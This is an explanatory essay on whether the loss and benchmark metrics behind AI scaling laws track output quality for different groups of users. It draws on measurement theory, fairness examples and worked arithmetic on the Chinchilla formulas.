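# Do the metrics in AI scaling laws measure what different groups of users value?

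## Scaling laws and the quantities they track

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts how an AI model will do on some measurement from the model's size, the amount of training data, or the computing power used to train it. The best-known scaling laws date from 2020 and 2022 and concern language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their curves are smooth over a very wide range of sizes. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, attributes the surge of investment in AI during the 2020s largely to faith in these predictions. Outside research papers, people usually shorten the finding to "performance improves with scale", which omits that the original studies measured how well a model predicts text.

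### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token can be a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. The program writes by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and web text that averaged about 1.4 tokens per word.

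The model computes the probabilities through a long chain of arithmetic, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that chain. Large models have billions of them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to set them. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token. Two of these (a multiplication and an addition) run the text through the model, and about four work out how each parameter should change. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens therefore takes roughly $6ND$ operations.

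Training has two stages. In pretraining, the parameters start at random values, the model predicts the next token over a very large body of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts every parameter to make the actual next token slightly more probable. In post-training, the model learns from human ratings of its answers or from rewards for completing tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits post-training with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Jared Kaplan was first author of the 2020 paper and is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic. The classic scaling laws describe only pretraining, but most people use only models that have been through both stages.

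### Loss and perplexity

The measurement in those laws is the loss, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the next token of text it has not seen before:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a text, "the", "cat" and "sat", probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 as each comes up, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. The loss is their average, 1.39 nats (the nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit). Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here exactly 4, which means the model's average uncertainty was the same as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens. Lower is better for both, and researchers use them interchangeably because each can be calculated from the other. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. Greene (2026), in *Compression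 and Intelligence*, gives a third interpretation, in terms of storage. With logarithms to base 2, the three tokens take 1, 2 and 3 bits, so six bits is the least space in which anyone who has the model could record that text.

Suppose a second model raises the probability of "cat" from 1/4 to 1/2, and a third raises "sat" from 1/8 to 1/4, each leaving the other probabilities unchanged. Both have an average loss of 1.16, so the average doesn't show which word each model got better at predicting.

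The loss also depends on whose text is used. Kaplan and colleagues trained and tested mainly on web pages linked to by users of the discussion site Reddit, and kept only links with at least three points of "karma", the site's vote tally. They treated this threshold as a rough sign that people had found the page interesting or useful. The metric therefore reflects some human preferences, but they are those of Reddit voters up to 2018, and they concern web pages rather than answers to questions. The way the text is cut into tokens also affects the loss, so Kaplan and colleagues warned that some of the constants in their formulas have no fundamental meaning.

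For research purposes the loss is still very convenient. It needs no human graders and it moves smoothly enough to forecast.

### The formulas

Earlier researchers had found power laws linking performance to the amount of data. What Kaplan and colleagues added in 2020 was a set of them for language models, covering size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. For a model short of nothing but parameters, they found

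$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where $N_c$ is a fitted constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, which is about 0.95. Taken literally, the curve heads for zero. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that it cannot get there, because nobody can predict natural language perfectly.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

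$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

with $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. The first term, $E$, is the loss of an ideal predictor, the part of the next token that no amount of skill could foresee. The second is the price of finite size: even a perfectly trained model with $N$ parameters falls short of the ideal. The third is the price of finite training, since the model takes a limited number of steps over a limited sample of text.

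Hoffmann and colleagues then built a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Putting those numbers in gives

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.937$$

Doubling the data to 2.8 trillion tokens leaves the first two terms unchanged and reduces the third to 0.134, giving a predicted loss of 1.908. Perplexity falls from 6.94 to 6.74, while training compute, $6ND$, doubles.

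A second doubling of the data would lower the loss by 0.024 and a third by 0.020, each requiring twice as much additional data as the one before. To halve the data term, a developer needs about twelve times the data. Under a power law with a small exponent, returns diminish throughout, although the line looks straight on the logarithmic axes that researchers favour.

A fall of 0.029 is 1.5% of the whole loss, but about 12% of the part above the floor, which is the only part that any model could remove. Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that distance from the floor might be the more meaningful figure, and that a small fall in it could go with a significant gain in quality, though they raised this only as a possibility. The formula does not relate nats to usefulness, so diminishing returns in loss do not by themselves imply diminishing returns for people.

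The two studies reached different conclusions about how to divide compute between model size and training data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both by the same factor. Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the difference to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the parameter updates shrink during training. The 2020 runs all used one fixed schedule, which made short training runs look worse than they could have been. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. The 2022 formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher, worse than the 1.94 it predicts for Chinchilla at a similar compute, and Chinchilla did outperform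 Gopher across a large range of tasks.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the 2022 coefficients in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours and positions in a published chart, refitted the same formula, and got $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as the 2022 team confirmed, and rounding had made the published exponents less accurate. With the new coefficients, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.974, and doubling its data lowers this to 1.957, a reduction of 0.017 compared with 0.029 under the old coefficients. The old coefficients also implied an optimum of about 70 training tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla itself and the two other methods in the 2022 paper had ratios of about 20. The refitted formula agrees with the lower ratio.

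So the law kept its form, though its constants changed. The constants also vary with the dataset. In one set of fits in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the floor $E$ is 1.37 for Cosmopedia, which contains machine-written textbooks and stories, and 2.40 for RedPajama, which is mostly web pages. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) reports that researchers still widely use the 2022 fitting method, though *Skaling* (2026) reports a newer form that predicts held-out training runs with smaller errors. These results give little reason to doubt that loss falls predictably with scale.

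### The choice of vertical axis

A scaling curve plots a quantity against model size, data or compute. Researchers choose that quantity, and studies have used at least three kinds.

Loss is the oldest of these metrics and has recently regained popularity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed it as a measure that AI companies could share, and published the record of Pachocki's own company, OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that loss on this record has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. OpenAI measured this loss on its own computer code, which is very different from text collected through Reddit links.

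The second choice is accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Hoffmann and colleagues used loss to design Chinchilla, then used benchmarks to show that it performed well. Their headline result was a score of 67.5% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. This was more than seven points higher than Gopher's score.

The third quantity is a capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. On the Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025 and its GPT-5.4 Pro scored 159 in March 2026. A statistical model determines the intervals on such a scale, as with IQ, so a ten-point gain from one starting score may not represent the same improvement as a ten-point gain from another.

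These axes can show different rates of progress for the same models. In November 2026, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* examined reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. It found that when the pretrained model's loss stayed the same, Epoch's index still rose at about half the speed of the best such models overall (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%). The likely reason is post-training, which the pretrained model's loss does not measure. Progress can also differ between benchmarks. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on other metrics around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on an index from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One explanation it offered is that developers had not aimed their recent training at that kind of task.

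Even developers do not always aim for the lowest loss their training budget allows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Many companies deliberately use far more tokens than this, because a small model trained on a lot of data is cheaper to run once people start using it.

### From a lower loss to a better result

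Claims that performance improves with scale are based on a loss, a benchmark score or an index, but listeners normally take them to mean that models are becoming more useful to people. Kaplan and colleagues recognized part of this gap in their first paper, writing that it would be important to investigate whether further falls in loss lead to improvement on language tasks that matter. Psychologists call the general issue construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports treating a number as a measure of what one cares about.

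Getting from the curve to the claim takes four steps:

1. Lower loss has to bring higher benchmark scores.
2. Higher benchmark scores have to go with outputs that people judge to be better.
3. What people judge to be better on average has to be what each group of users judges to be better, whether the groups differ by language, age, profession or culture.
4. Outputs that people judge to be better have to help them achieve more: a correct tax return, a working program, a pupil who has understood the lesson.

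Each step could hold even if the next one fails. A model might pass more exams but write answers that people like less, or please its users without helping them. The steps also need different evidence, since a laboratory can check the first without involving users, but checking the fourth requires people to do real work with models of different sizes. In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) complain that benchmark results inform discussion of scaling although even the latest benchmarks do not predict how a model will perform in real-world settings.

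The third step got little attention in this literature until Diaz and Madaio (2024) made it the main issue in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, which first circulated in 2023. They describe performance as improving "superlinearly" with data. This is wrong for loss, which falls by less with each added token, but their question does not depend on it. If communities have different and sometimes conflicting ideas of a good output, a rising curve on any single metric does not show for whom the model has improved.

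## What a metric must do to count as a measure of quality

Asking for whom a model has improved assumes that someone can measure how good it is for a person. Psychologists have long faced a similar problem. They can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they give people a test and infer the attribute from the answers. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such an attribute a construct and described what evidence would justify the inference. The usefulness of a chatbot's answers is also a construct. A developer can count correct answers or compute a loss, but has to infer usefulness from these measurements.

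### Constructs and the predictions around them

Some tests can be validated without a theory of what they measure. An employer who gives applicants a block-stacking test may care only whether high scorers later do the job well. Later job performance is then the criterion, and a correlation between it and the test scores is enough to validate the test. Cronbach and Meehl were concerned with the harder case, in which nobody accepts any single criterion as adequate.

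They solved this by defining a construct by its place in a web of predictions, which they called a nomological network. In an invented example, a researcher believes that test X measures proneness to anxiety. If it does, students with high scores should sweat more when told they have failed an exam, their friends should rate them as tense, and they should score high on an older anxiety scale. Their scores should be unrelated to their career aims, because a correlation would suggest that the test measures academic ambition instead. Each result that matches its prediction supports the researcher's interpretation. When one doesn't, the problem may be in the test, the other measure or the theory, and the correlation alone isn't enough to tell which.

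On this view, validity is a matter of degree, and researchers can sometimes put bounds on it. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which the researcher's definition of creativity excludes. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two have in common, so at least 16% of the variation in test scores is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, the researcher can tentatively count at least 36% as relevant. The share that reflects creativity is then between 36% and 84%.

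A metric that disagrees with users about a chatbot's output is not necessarily wrong, even though users' reactions seem the obvious criterion. Cronbach and Meehl's account of the thermometer illustrates this. People first judged temperature by touch. Mercury columns agreed with touch only roughly, but different observers got the same readings from them, and samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading each time. Eventually a physical theory explained why mercury expands with heat, and touch stopped being the standard. A metric for text could replace users' impressions in the same way, for instance by catching factual errors that readers miss. But the thermometer replaced touch because it gave regular results and had a theory behind it, and anyone who prefers a metric to users' reactions needs comparable support.

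In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and act on a test's scores, rather than of the test itself, a view he restated in 1995 in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. The same test can therefore support one use and not another, and researchers have to keep checking whether its scores mean the same thing across groups of people. Messick named two general ways for an interpretation to fail. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. In construct-irrelevant variance, something else affects the scores, as when a history exam in difficult English lowers the marks of pupils who know the history but read English poorly.

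Philosophers still dispute which account of validity to use. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares Cronbach and Meehl's network and Messick's approach with Borsboom's account, under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben finds Borsboom's account too demanding for language models because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network because it gives a word such as "reasoning" a definite meaning, while Messick's approach does little to define the construct.

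That preference makes sense for capabilities. Output quality is a different kind of construct because it depends on the users as well as the model. People also act on the interpretation that "performance is improving" when they invest in a model or buy access to it. Messick's account therefore fits this question better, although the network is still needed to specify what quality is. Freiesleben allows for combining the two accounts when considering the legal or ethical implications of scores.

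### Reliability and validity in a writing assistant

Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought these ideas to computing in *Measurement and Fairness* and sorted the evidence into reliability and seven aspects of validity. As an example, suppose a writing assistant suggests how to continue a sentence, and its developer uses the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that writers accept, to measure how much the assistant helps people write well.

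Reliability means that repeated measurements agree when nothing has changed. If the acceptance rate of an unchanged assistant is 30% one week and 45% the next, with similar writers, then a ten-point lead for a new version is weak evidence that it is better. Jacobs and Wallach cite a respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience whose official effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 to 96 in a year. Averaging reduces this kind of error. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), only 79% of individual tests had the same verdict in all three runs, yet the models' overall scores correlated at 0.98 or higher between runs. Averaging does not remove errors that always go in the same direction, and a metric with very consistent results can still measure the wrong thing.

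A metric has face validity if it looks like a plausible measure of quality. One that ranked random words above sensible suggestions would clearly fail this test. Acceptance rate easily passes, but passing is only weak evidence that a metric measures quality.

Acceptance rate does worse on content validity, which requires a metric to cover every important part of the construct. It leaves out whether the finished letter is accurate and suits its reader. It also omits the value of a suggestion that the writer rejected but that prompted a better sentence.

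To test convergent validity, the developer would check whether versions with higher acceptance rates also do better on an established measure of the same thing, such as experienced editors' ratings of the finished drafts. This check is only as good as the established measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) shows how unreliable the check can be for "AI judges", language models that grade text. Researchers usually validate these judges by their correlation with human ratings. In SummEval, a widely used set of rated news summaries, the human raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5. Later studies had AI judges use other scales, such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and one of these studies did not define fluency. A high correlation under those conditions does not show what the two sets of ratings have in common.

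Discriminant validity requires that a metric not track some other construct. Acceptance rate might rise only because the suggestions became shorter, since a writer will accept a single word more readily than a paragraph. Chehbouni and colleagues report that AI judges often mix up fluency and relevance. A score meant to measure knowledge can also partly measure formatting. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its rankings of models with those from HELM, a public evaluation project. The mean correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks, but 0.25 on four others that required a free-form answer to match a label exactly. The second figure is probably lower because HELM's prompts contained worked examples and the paper's did not, so some models gave answers in the wrong form. The comparison covered only three models, so both figures are rough.

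A metric has predictive validity if it predicts outcomes that are not part of the metric, such as whether letters written with the higher-scoring version get more replies or whether the writers are still using that version three months later. Jacobs and Wallach treat support for accepted hypotheses about the construct as a separate criterion, but other researchers count it as part of predictive validity.

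Consequential validity concerns what happens once people act on the numbers. If the developer tunes the assistant to maximise acceptance, it may offer stock phrases that nobody objects to, and everyone's letters may start to sound alike. This would be a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being good once people aim at it. Jacobs and Wallach treat consequences as a separate aspect of validity. Messick counted a bad consequence against validity only if it came from something the test omitted or wrongly included. In his view, an unwelcome result of an accurate measurement is a policy problem.

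### The metric and the quality behind it

Diaz and Madaio wrote the gap into the scaling claim itself. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a training dataset and $\pi(\mathcal{D})$ the model that a developer trains on it. The quality of the model's output for a population of people $\mathcal{U}$ is

$$\mu^*(\mathcal{U}, \pi(\mathcal{D}))$$

which nobody can observe, or can observe only at great expense. What researchers compute is

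$$\mu(U, \pi(\mathcal{D}))$$

where $\mu$ is a metric and $U$ is a sample of data from or about users. There are two substitutions here, a formula for the quality and a sample for the population. In the 2020 scaling laws the formula was the loss and the sample was a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

Now take a small dataset $\mathcal{D}_1$ and a larger one $\mathcal{D}_2$. The claim that performance improves with scale is

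$$\mu^*(\mathcal{U}, \pi(\mathcal{D}_1)) < \mu^*(\mathcal{U}, \pi(\mathcal{D}_2))$$

whereas the evidence for it, with the sign reversed for a metric like loss, is

$$\mu(U, \pi(\mathcal{D}_1)) < \mu(U, \pi(\mathcal{D}_2))$$

The second inequality implies the first only if $\mu$ and $\mu^*$ move together over the whole range of the curve. Checking this on small models doesn't guarantee that it holds for large ones.

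Diaz and Madaio give several reasons why the link may shift. One is that people and their circumstances change. Media companies have used the time people spend on an item as a sign of its relevance, but faster connections and devices change that time without changing the relevance. A system's users also change as it spreads, because early adopters rarely resemble later users. If a writing assistant's first users were programmers, its acceptance rate may mean something different once nurses and pensioners start using it.

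Developers also use different metrics at different stages. They typically screen many candidate models on data that paid annotators have labelled, which is quick and cheap, then test the few that pass on real users. The behaviour of real users may be the better guide to quality, but a model they would have liked can still be dropped at the screening stage, before any of them try it.

A third difficulty is that people use the same product for tasks with different aims. Someone who wants a particular website needs it at the top of the search results, so a suitable metric is reciprocal rank, which is one divided by the position of the first correct result. Someone reviewing a scientific literature needs all the relevant papers, so a suitable metric is recall, the share of them that the search finds. If ten relevant results exist, one search engine might put a relevant result first but find only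 two of them, while another puts its first relevant result second but finds nine. The first engine has the higher reciprocal rank (1 against 0.5) and the second has the higher recall (0.9 against 0.2), so which engine is better depends on the task. Predictive typing has the same problem, since a suggestion that suits a chat with friends may be useless in a scientific paper.

These arguments show that a metric can fail to track quality. Diaz and Madaio ran no experiment to measure how often this happens, and a given metric may track quality well for a given task.

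### Disagreement about what quality is

Cronbach and Meehl noticed that a measure is harder to validate when people understand the quality differently. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks on others and a colleague includes repressed hostility, then evidence that convinces the colleague that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first psychologist that it doesn't. They can't validate the test together until they say which meaning they intend.

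Jacobs and Wallach call a construct of this kind essentially contested, meaning that people understand it in several ways, some of which conflict. Fairness is their main example. COMPAS is a program that US courts have used to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Critics called it unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than it did white defendants. The company that developed it replied that it was fair because defendants rated high risk were equally likely to reoffend in both groups. When the two groups reoffend at different rates, no such program can meet both standards, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. Better data would not have ended the dispute, because the two sides held different values and had built them into different formulas for fairness.

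People can disagree in the same way about the quality of a piece of writing. One person wants an assistant to turn a letter into standard business English, and another wants it to fix the spelling and leave the regional turns of phrase alone. If they would still disagree about which draft is better after observing $\mu^*$ perfectly, there is no single $\mu^*$ to estimate, and each of them needs their own. Some disagreements would end if both people could observe $\mu^*$. For example, a user who prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one is usually mistaken about the facts, and would change their preference on learning them.

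Jacobs and Wallach ask developers to state which understanding of a contested construct a metric stands for, so that others can reject it. They do not conclude that people should stop measuring such constructs. Developers often have more than one understanding to choose from. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers, and 47.8% of the definitions it found were contested.

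### The same score in different groups

Comparisons between groups can be misleading even when everyone understands the construct in the same way. Jacobs and Wallach mention a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. A man and a woman of the same height will therefore tend to report different heights, and the reported average difference between the sexes will be too large.

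Psychologists call the property that is missing here measurement invariance. D'Urso, De Roover and colleagues (2021), in *Scale length does matter*, give a formal definition which, for a quality score, reads

$$P(\text{score} \mid \text{quality}, \text{group}) = P(\text{score} \mid \text{quality})$$

At any given level of true quality, the probability of each score must be the same whichever group a person belongs to. Groups may still have different average scores, but only because true quality differs between them.

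A failure of invariance can do serious harm. US health systems have used software to identify the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and several such programs measured need by predicted costs. Patients with poor access to doctors have lower costs for the same illness. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose study Jacobs and Wallach discuss, found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health, and that only 18% of the patients one program selected were Black.

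Invariance comes in levels, which are easiest to see if the score in group $g$ depends on quality $q$ along a straight line:

$$\text{score} = a_g + b_g\,q + \text{error}$$

Configural invariance means that the same items measure the same constructs in every group. Metric invariance adds that the slope $b_g$ is equal across groups, and scalar invariance adds that the starting point $a_g$ is also equal. If the slopes are equal but the starting points differ, a ten-point gain represents the same improvement in each group, but a score of 60 may not represent the same quality. Claims that scaling produces the same improvement across groups therefore require metric invariance but not scalar invariance.

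In practice, scales often reach only the middle level. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* tested its questionnaires on Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples and found configural and metric invariance for every scale, but not scalar invariance. Its data can show how answers relate to one another within each language, but a difference between the two averages is hard to interpret. These checks are less developed for language models. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which examines bias scores across languages, reports finding no earlier study that measured how much such scores vary when researchers repeat the procedure in the same language. Without that figure, researchers can't tell whether a gap between languages is noise.

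A metric can diverge from a group's experience of quality. Suppose output quality depends on accuracy and tone, each scored from 0 to 1. Group A gives accuracy a weight of 0.9 and tone 0.1, while Group B gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6. A developer who measures only accuracy replaces a small model with a larger one that is more accurate but more brusque.

| | Small model | Larger model | Change |
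|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (the metric) | 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.15 |
| Tone | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Quality for group A | 0.71 | 0.825 | +0.115 |
| Quality for group B | 0.76 | 0.70 | −0.06 |

For group B, quality falls from $0.4 \times 0.70 + 0.6 \times 0.80 = 0.76$ with the small model to $0.4 \times 0.85 + 0.6 \times 0.60 = 0.70$ with the larger one. The metric rises by 0.15 even though quality falls for everyone in the group. Invariance fails because a quality of about 0.7 corresponds to a score of 0.70 for group A, using the small model, and a score of 0.85 for group B, using the larger one.

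The weights are invented, but the result doesn't depend on their exact values. For a group that gives accuracy a weight of $w$ and tone a weight of $1-w$, quality changes by $0.15w - 0.20(1-w) = 0.35w - 0.20$, which is negative whenever $w$ is below 4/7, or about 0.57. The result also doesn't require a unit of quality to mean the same thing to both groups, since each group compares the two models by its own standard.

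Disaggregated evaluation, the usual remedy for misleading averages, would not help here. It means reporting the metric separately for each group, and if the larger model is equally accurate for both groups, the developer would report a gain of 0.15 for each. Group B's loss appears only in a metric that includes tone and weights it as group B does. Diaz and Madaio stress that their argument differs in this way from most research on unfair AI systems, which applies one metric to several groups and looks for gaps.

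### Whether a correct ranking is enough

Defenders of benchmarks can reasonably argue that a metric only needs to rank two models correctly to help someone choose between them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) takes this view of ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs label photographs. A program's error rate on ImageNet is a poor guide to its error rate on other photographs, but its ranking against other programs holds up much better. That ranking is enough for engineers who want to track progress.

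*Position* (2025), which opposes giving AI systems tests made for humans, accepts the case for rankings but adds that they are stable only among models with the same training data. This condition is often met in experiments within one laboratory, but generally not in comparisons between rival companies' products. Rankings are also less reliable when models' scores are close. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a program that estimates a model's missing benchmark scores from the ones it has. The program ordered pairs of models correctly 92.1% of the time when their true scores were at least five points apart, and less often when near-ties were included.

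The larger problem is that these studies only compare one $\mu$ with another. They show that a ranking on one set of tasks holds on a similar set, which is evidence about reliability and generalisation, but a stable ranking can still be the reverse of group B's.

A ranking by $\mu$ suffices only if a higher $\mu$ goes with a higher $\mu^*$ in every group that the claim covers. For a metric like accuracy, this holds whenever the higher-scoring model is at least as good in every other respect that any of the groups cares about. If tone had stayed at 0.80 in the example, quality would have risen to 0.845 for group A and to 0.82 for group B, and any group that gave accuracy some weight would have preferred the larger model. A developer can check this without knowing anyone's weights, by measuring the other attributes and confirming that none has declined, but it is hard to know which attributes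 to measure.

Even then, the ranking doesn't show how much quality improves. With tone constant, the metric still rises by 0.15, but quality rises by 0.135 for group A and by only 0.06 for group B. Both groups should prefer the larger model if it costs the same, but if it costs twice as much, group A might reasonably pay for it and group B might reasonably refuse. Rescaling a metric can also keep the models in the same order while turning a scaling curve that flattens into one that steepens. Someone who defends a metric only as a way of ranking models therefore can't also argue from the shape of its curve.

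## Whether lower loss means better output

A model with lower loss can still produce worse output. Researchers compute loss on text that people have written, but users read text that the model wrote. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, showed that a model can have excellent loss and poor output, or the reverse. Their paper is about image generation, but the argument applies to text almost unchanged.

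### Low loss with terrible output

Take a good language model $p$ and a useless one $q$ that picks every token at random. Now build a third model, $m$, which tosses a weighted coin before each document and follows $q$ 99% of the time and $p$ 1% of the time. The probability it gives to a document $x$ is

$$m(x) = 0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)$$

Anyone who asks $m$ for a hundred documents will get about 99 that are pure noise. But $q(x)$ can't be negative, so $m(x)$ is at least $0.01\,p(x)$, and therefore

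$$-\ln m(x) \le -\ln p(x) + \ln 100$$

Ruining 99% of a model's output raises its total loss on a document by at most $\ln 100$, about 4.6 nats, however long the document is. Over 1,000 tokens, that is 0.0046 nats per token. By the original 2022 formula, doubling Chinchilla's training data would lower its loss by 0.029 nats per token, about six times as much. An extra 4.6 nats would also go unnoticed in comparisons between image models. Theis and colleagues, who credit the argument to van den Oord and Dambre, note that the gap between two ordinary models can be thousands of nats even for images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

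The penalty is small because the test documents are real. After a few sensible words, the noise model is very unlikely to be the source of the text, so $m$ makes the same predictions as $p$ from then on. Nearly all of the 4.6 nats come from the opening tokens.

This also means that $m$ would answer questions well. Once it has read a prompt $x$, the odds that it continues with noise are $99\,q(x)/p(x)$. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, $q$ has a loss of 10.8 nats on every token. If $p$ averages 4 nats per token on a ten-token question, the odds of noise are far below one in a billion billion. Theis and colleagues make the same point about image models, which can fill in the missing part of a picture well even if the images they generate from scratch are awful. A chatbot would be ruined only if the random choice between $p$ and noise came after the question. It could then read the question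 properly and still write noise 99% of the time, and its loss would again rise by at most 4.6 nats per answer.

A less contrived fault has a similar effect. Suppose that at every token a model gives 1% of its probability to words that make no sense there. Its loss rises by $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats per token. The chance that it gets through a 500-token answer without picking one of those words is $0.99^{500}$, about 0.7%, so almost every answer of that length contains at least one. Developers can remove most of these words by having the program choose only among the most probable tokens when it writes, but this doesn't change the measured loss.

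### High loss with good output

In a footnote to *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives an example of the opposite failure, a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token containing that letter. Since $-\ln 0$ is infinite, a single "size" or "zebra" in the test text makes the average loss infinite. The model's answers could still be superb, since Georges Perec wrote an entire French novel without the letter E, which is much harder to avoid than Z.

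The problem also arises when the probability is tiny but not zero. If the model gave such tokens a probability of one in a billion, each would have a loss of 20.7 nats, and one such token in every 500 would add about 0.04 nats to the average loss. That is more than doubling the training data would take off Chinchilla's loss.

Theis and colleagues give the example of a lookup table. A program that stores enough training photographs and displays one at random will produce convincing pictures but will be bad at predicting new photographs. A customer-service program with 500 well-written stock replies would be the text equivalent. It might help most of the people who write in, but it would be very bad at predicting what people write.

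### Why trained models seldom go to these extremes

People would have to build these models on purpose. Pretraining adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, and removing the coin toss could lower a model's loss by up to 4.6 nats per document. Training would also soon raise the probability a model gives to the letter Z. A model that reached the lowest possible loss would write text with exactly the same statistics as its training text, so it could not add noise.

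Loss and output quality should therefore roughly agree among models trained in the same way for the same objective. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Gerhard and colleagues, in which models with better likelihoods also produced image patches that people more often mistook for real ones. But the patches were small, and every model had been trained for likelihood. Theis and colleagues warn that the correlation might disappear among models trained for other objectives.

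Lower loss can fail to mean better output because minimising loss encourages a model to cover all the data. In one experiment, researchers fitted a single bell curve to data that formed several clusters. The curve with the lowest loss was wide and covered every cluster, along with the empty space between them. Two other fitting criteria gave a narrow curve that covered only one cluster. The wide curve is better for compression, which has to handle any data it receives, but many of its samples fall in the empty space. Someone who asks for a cover letter wants one good letter and doesn't need a model that covers every letter anyone might write.

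Even a perfect predictor would only write typical text, which is often not good text. Suppose that 30% of the web pages discussing some question get the answer wrong. At the token where the answer appears, the lowest possible loss comes from giving the wrong answer a probability of 30%:

$$-0.3\ln 0.3 - 0.7\ln 0.7 \approx 0.61$$

A model that gives the wrong answer only 5% of the time has a higher loss on the same token, $-0.3\ln 0.05 - 0.7\ln 0.95 \approx 0.93$, even though it is clearly the better model for anyone asking the question.

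### What the average counts

Every token of the test text has the same weight in the loss, although some matter to readers far more than others. Consider a 300-token answer about a medicine in which one token is the dose. Model A gives the correct dose a probability of 0.9 and model B gives it 0.1, so model B, when sampled, gets the dose wrong nine times out of ten. This adds $\ln 9$, about 2.2 nats, to model B's total loss relative to model A's, which is only 0.007 per token once averaged. Model B can match model A's loss by giving each of the other 299 tokens a probability about 0.7% higher than model A does, for example 0.504 instead of 0.500.

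The choice of test text also decides whose writing counts. If a fraction $w_g$ of the test tokens comes from source $g$, the reported loss is

$$L = \sum_g w_g L_g$$

Suppose 95% of the tokens are computer code and 5% are personal letters. A new model lowers the loss on code by 0.03 and raises the loss on letters by 0.2. The overall loss still falls, by 0.0185, and the developer reports progress. The same arithmetic applies to languages and dialects.

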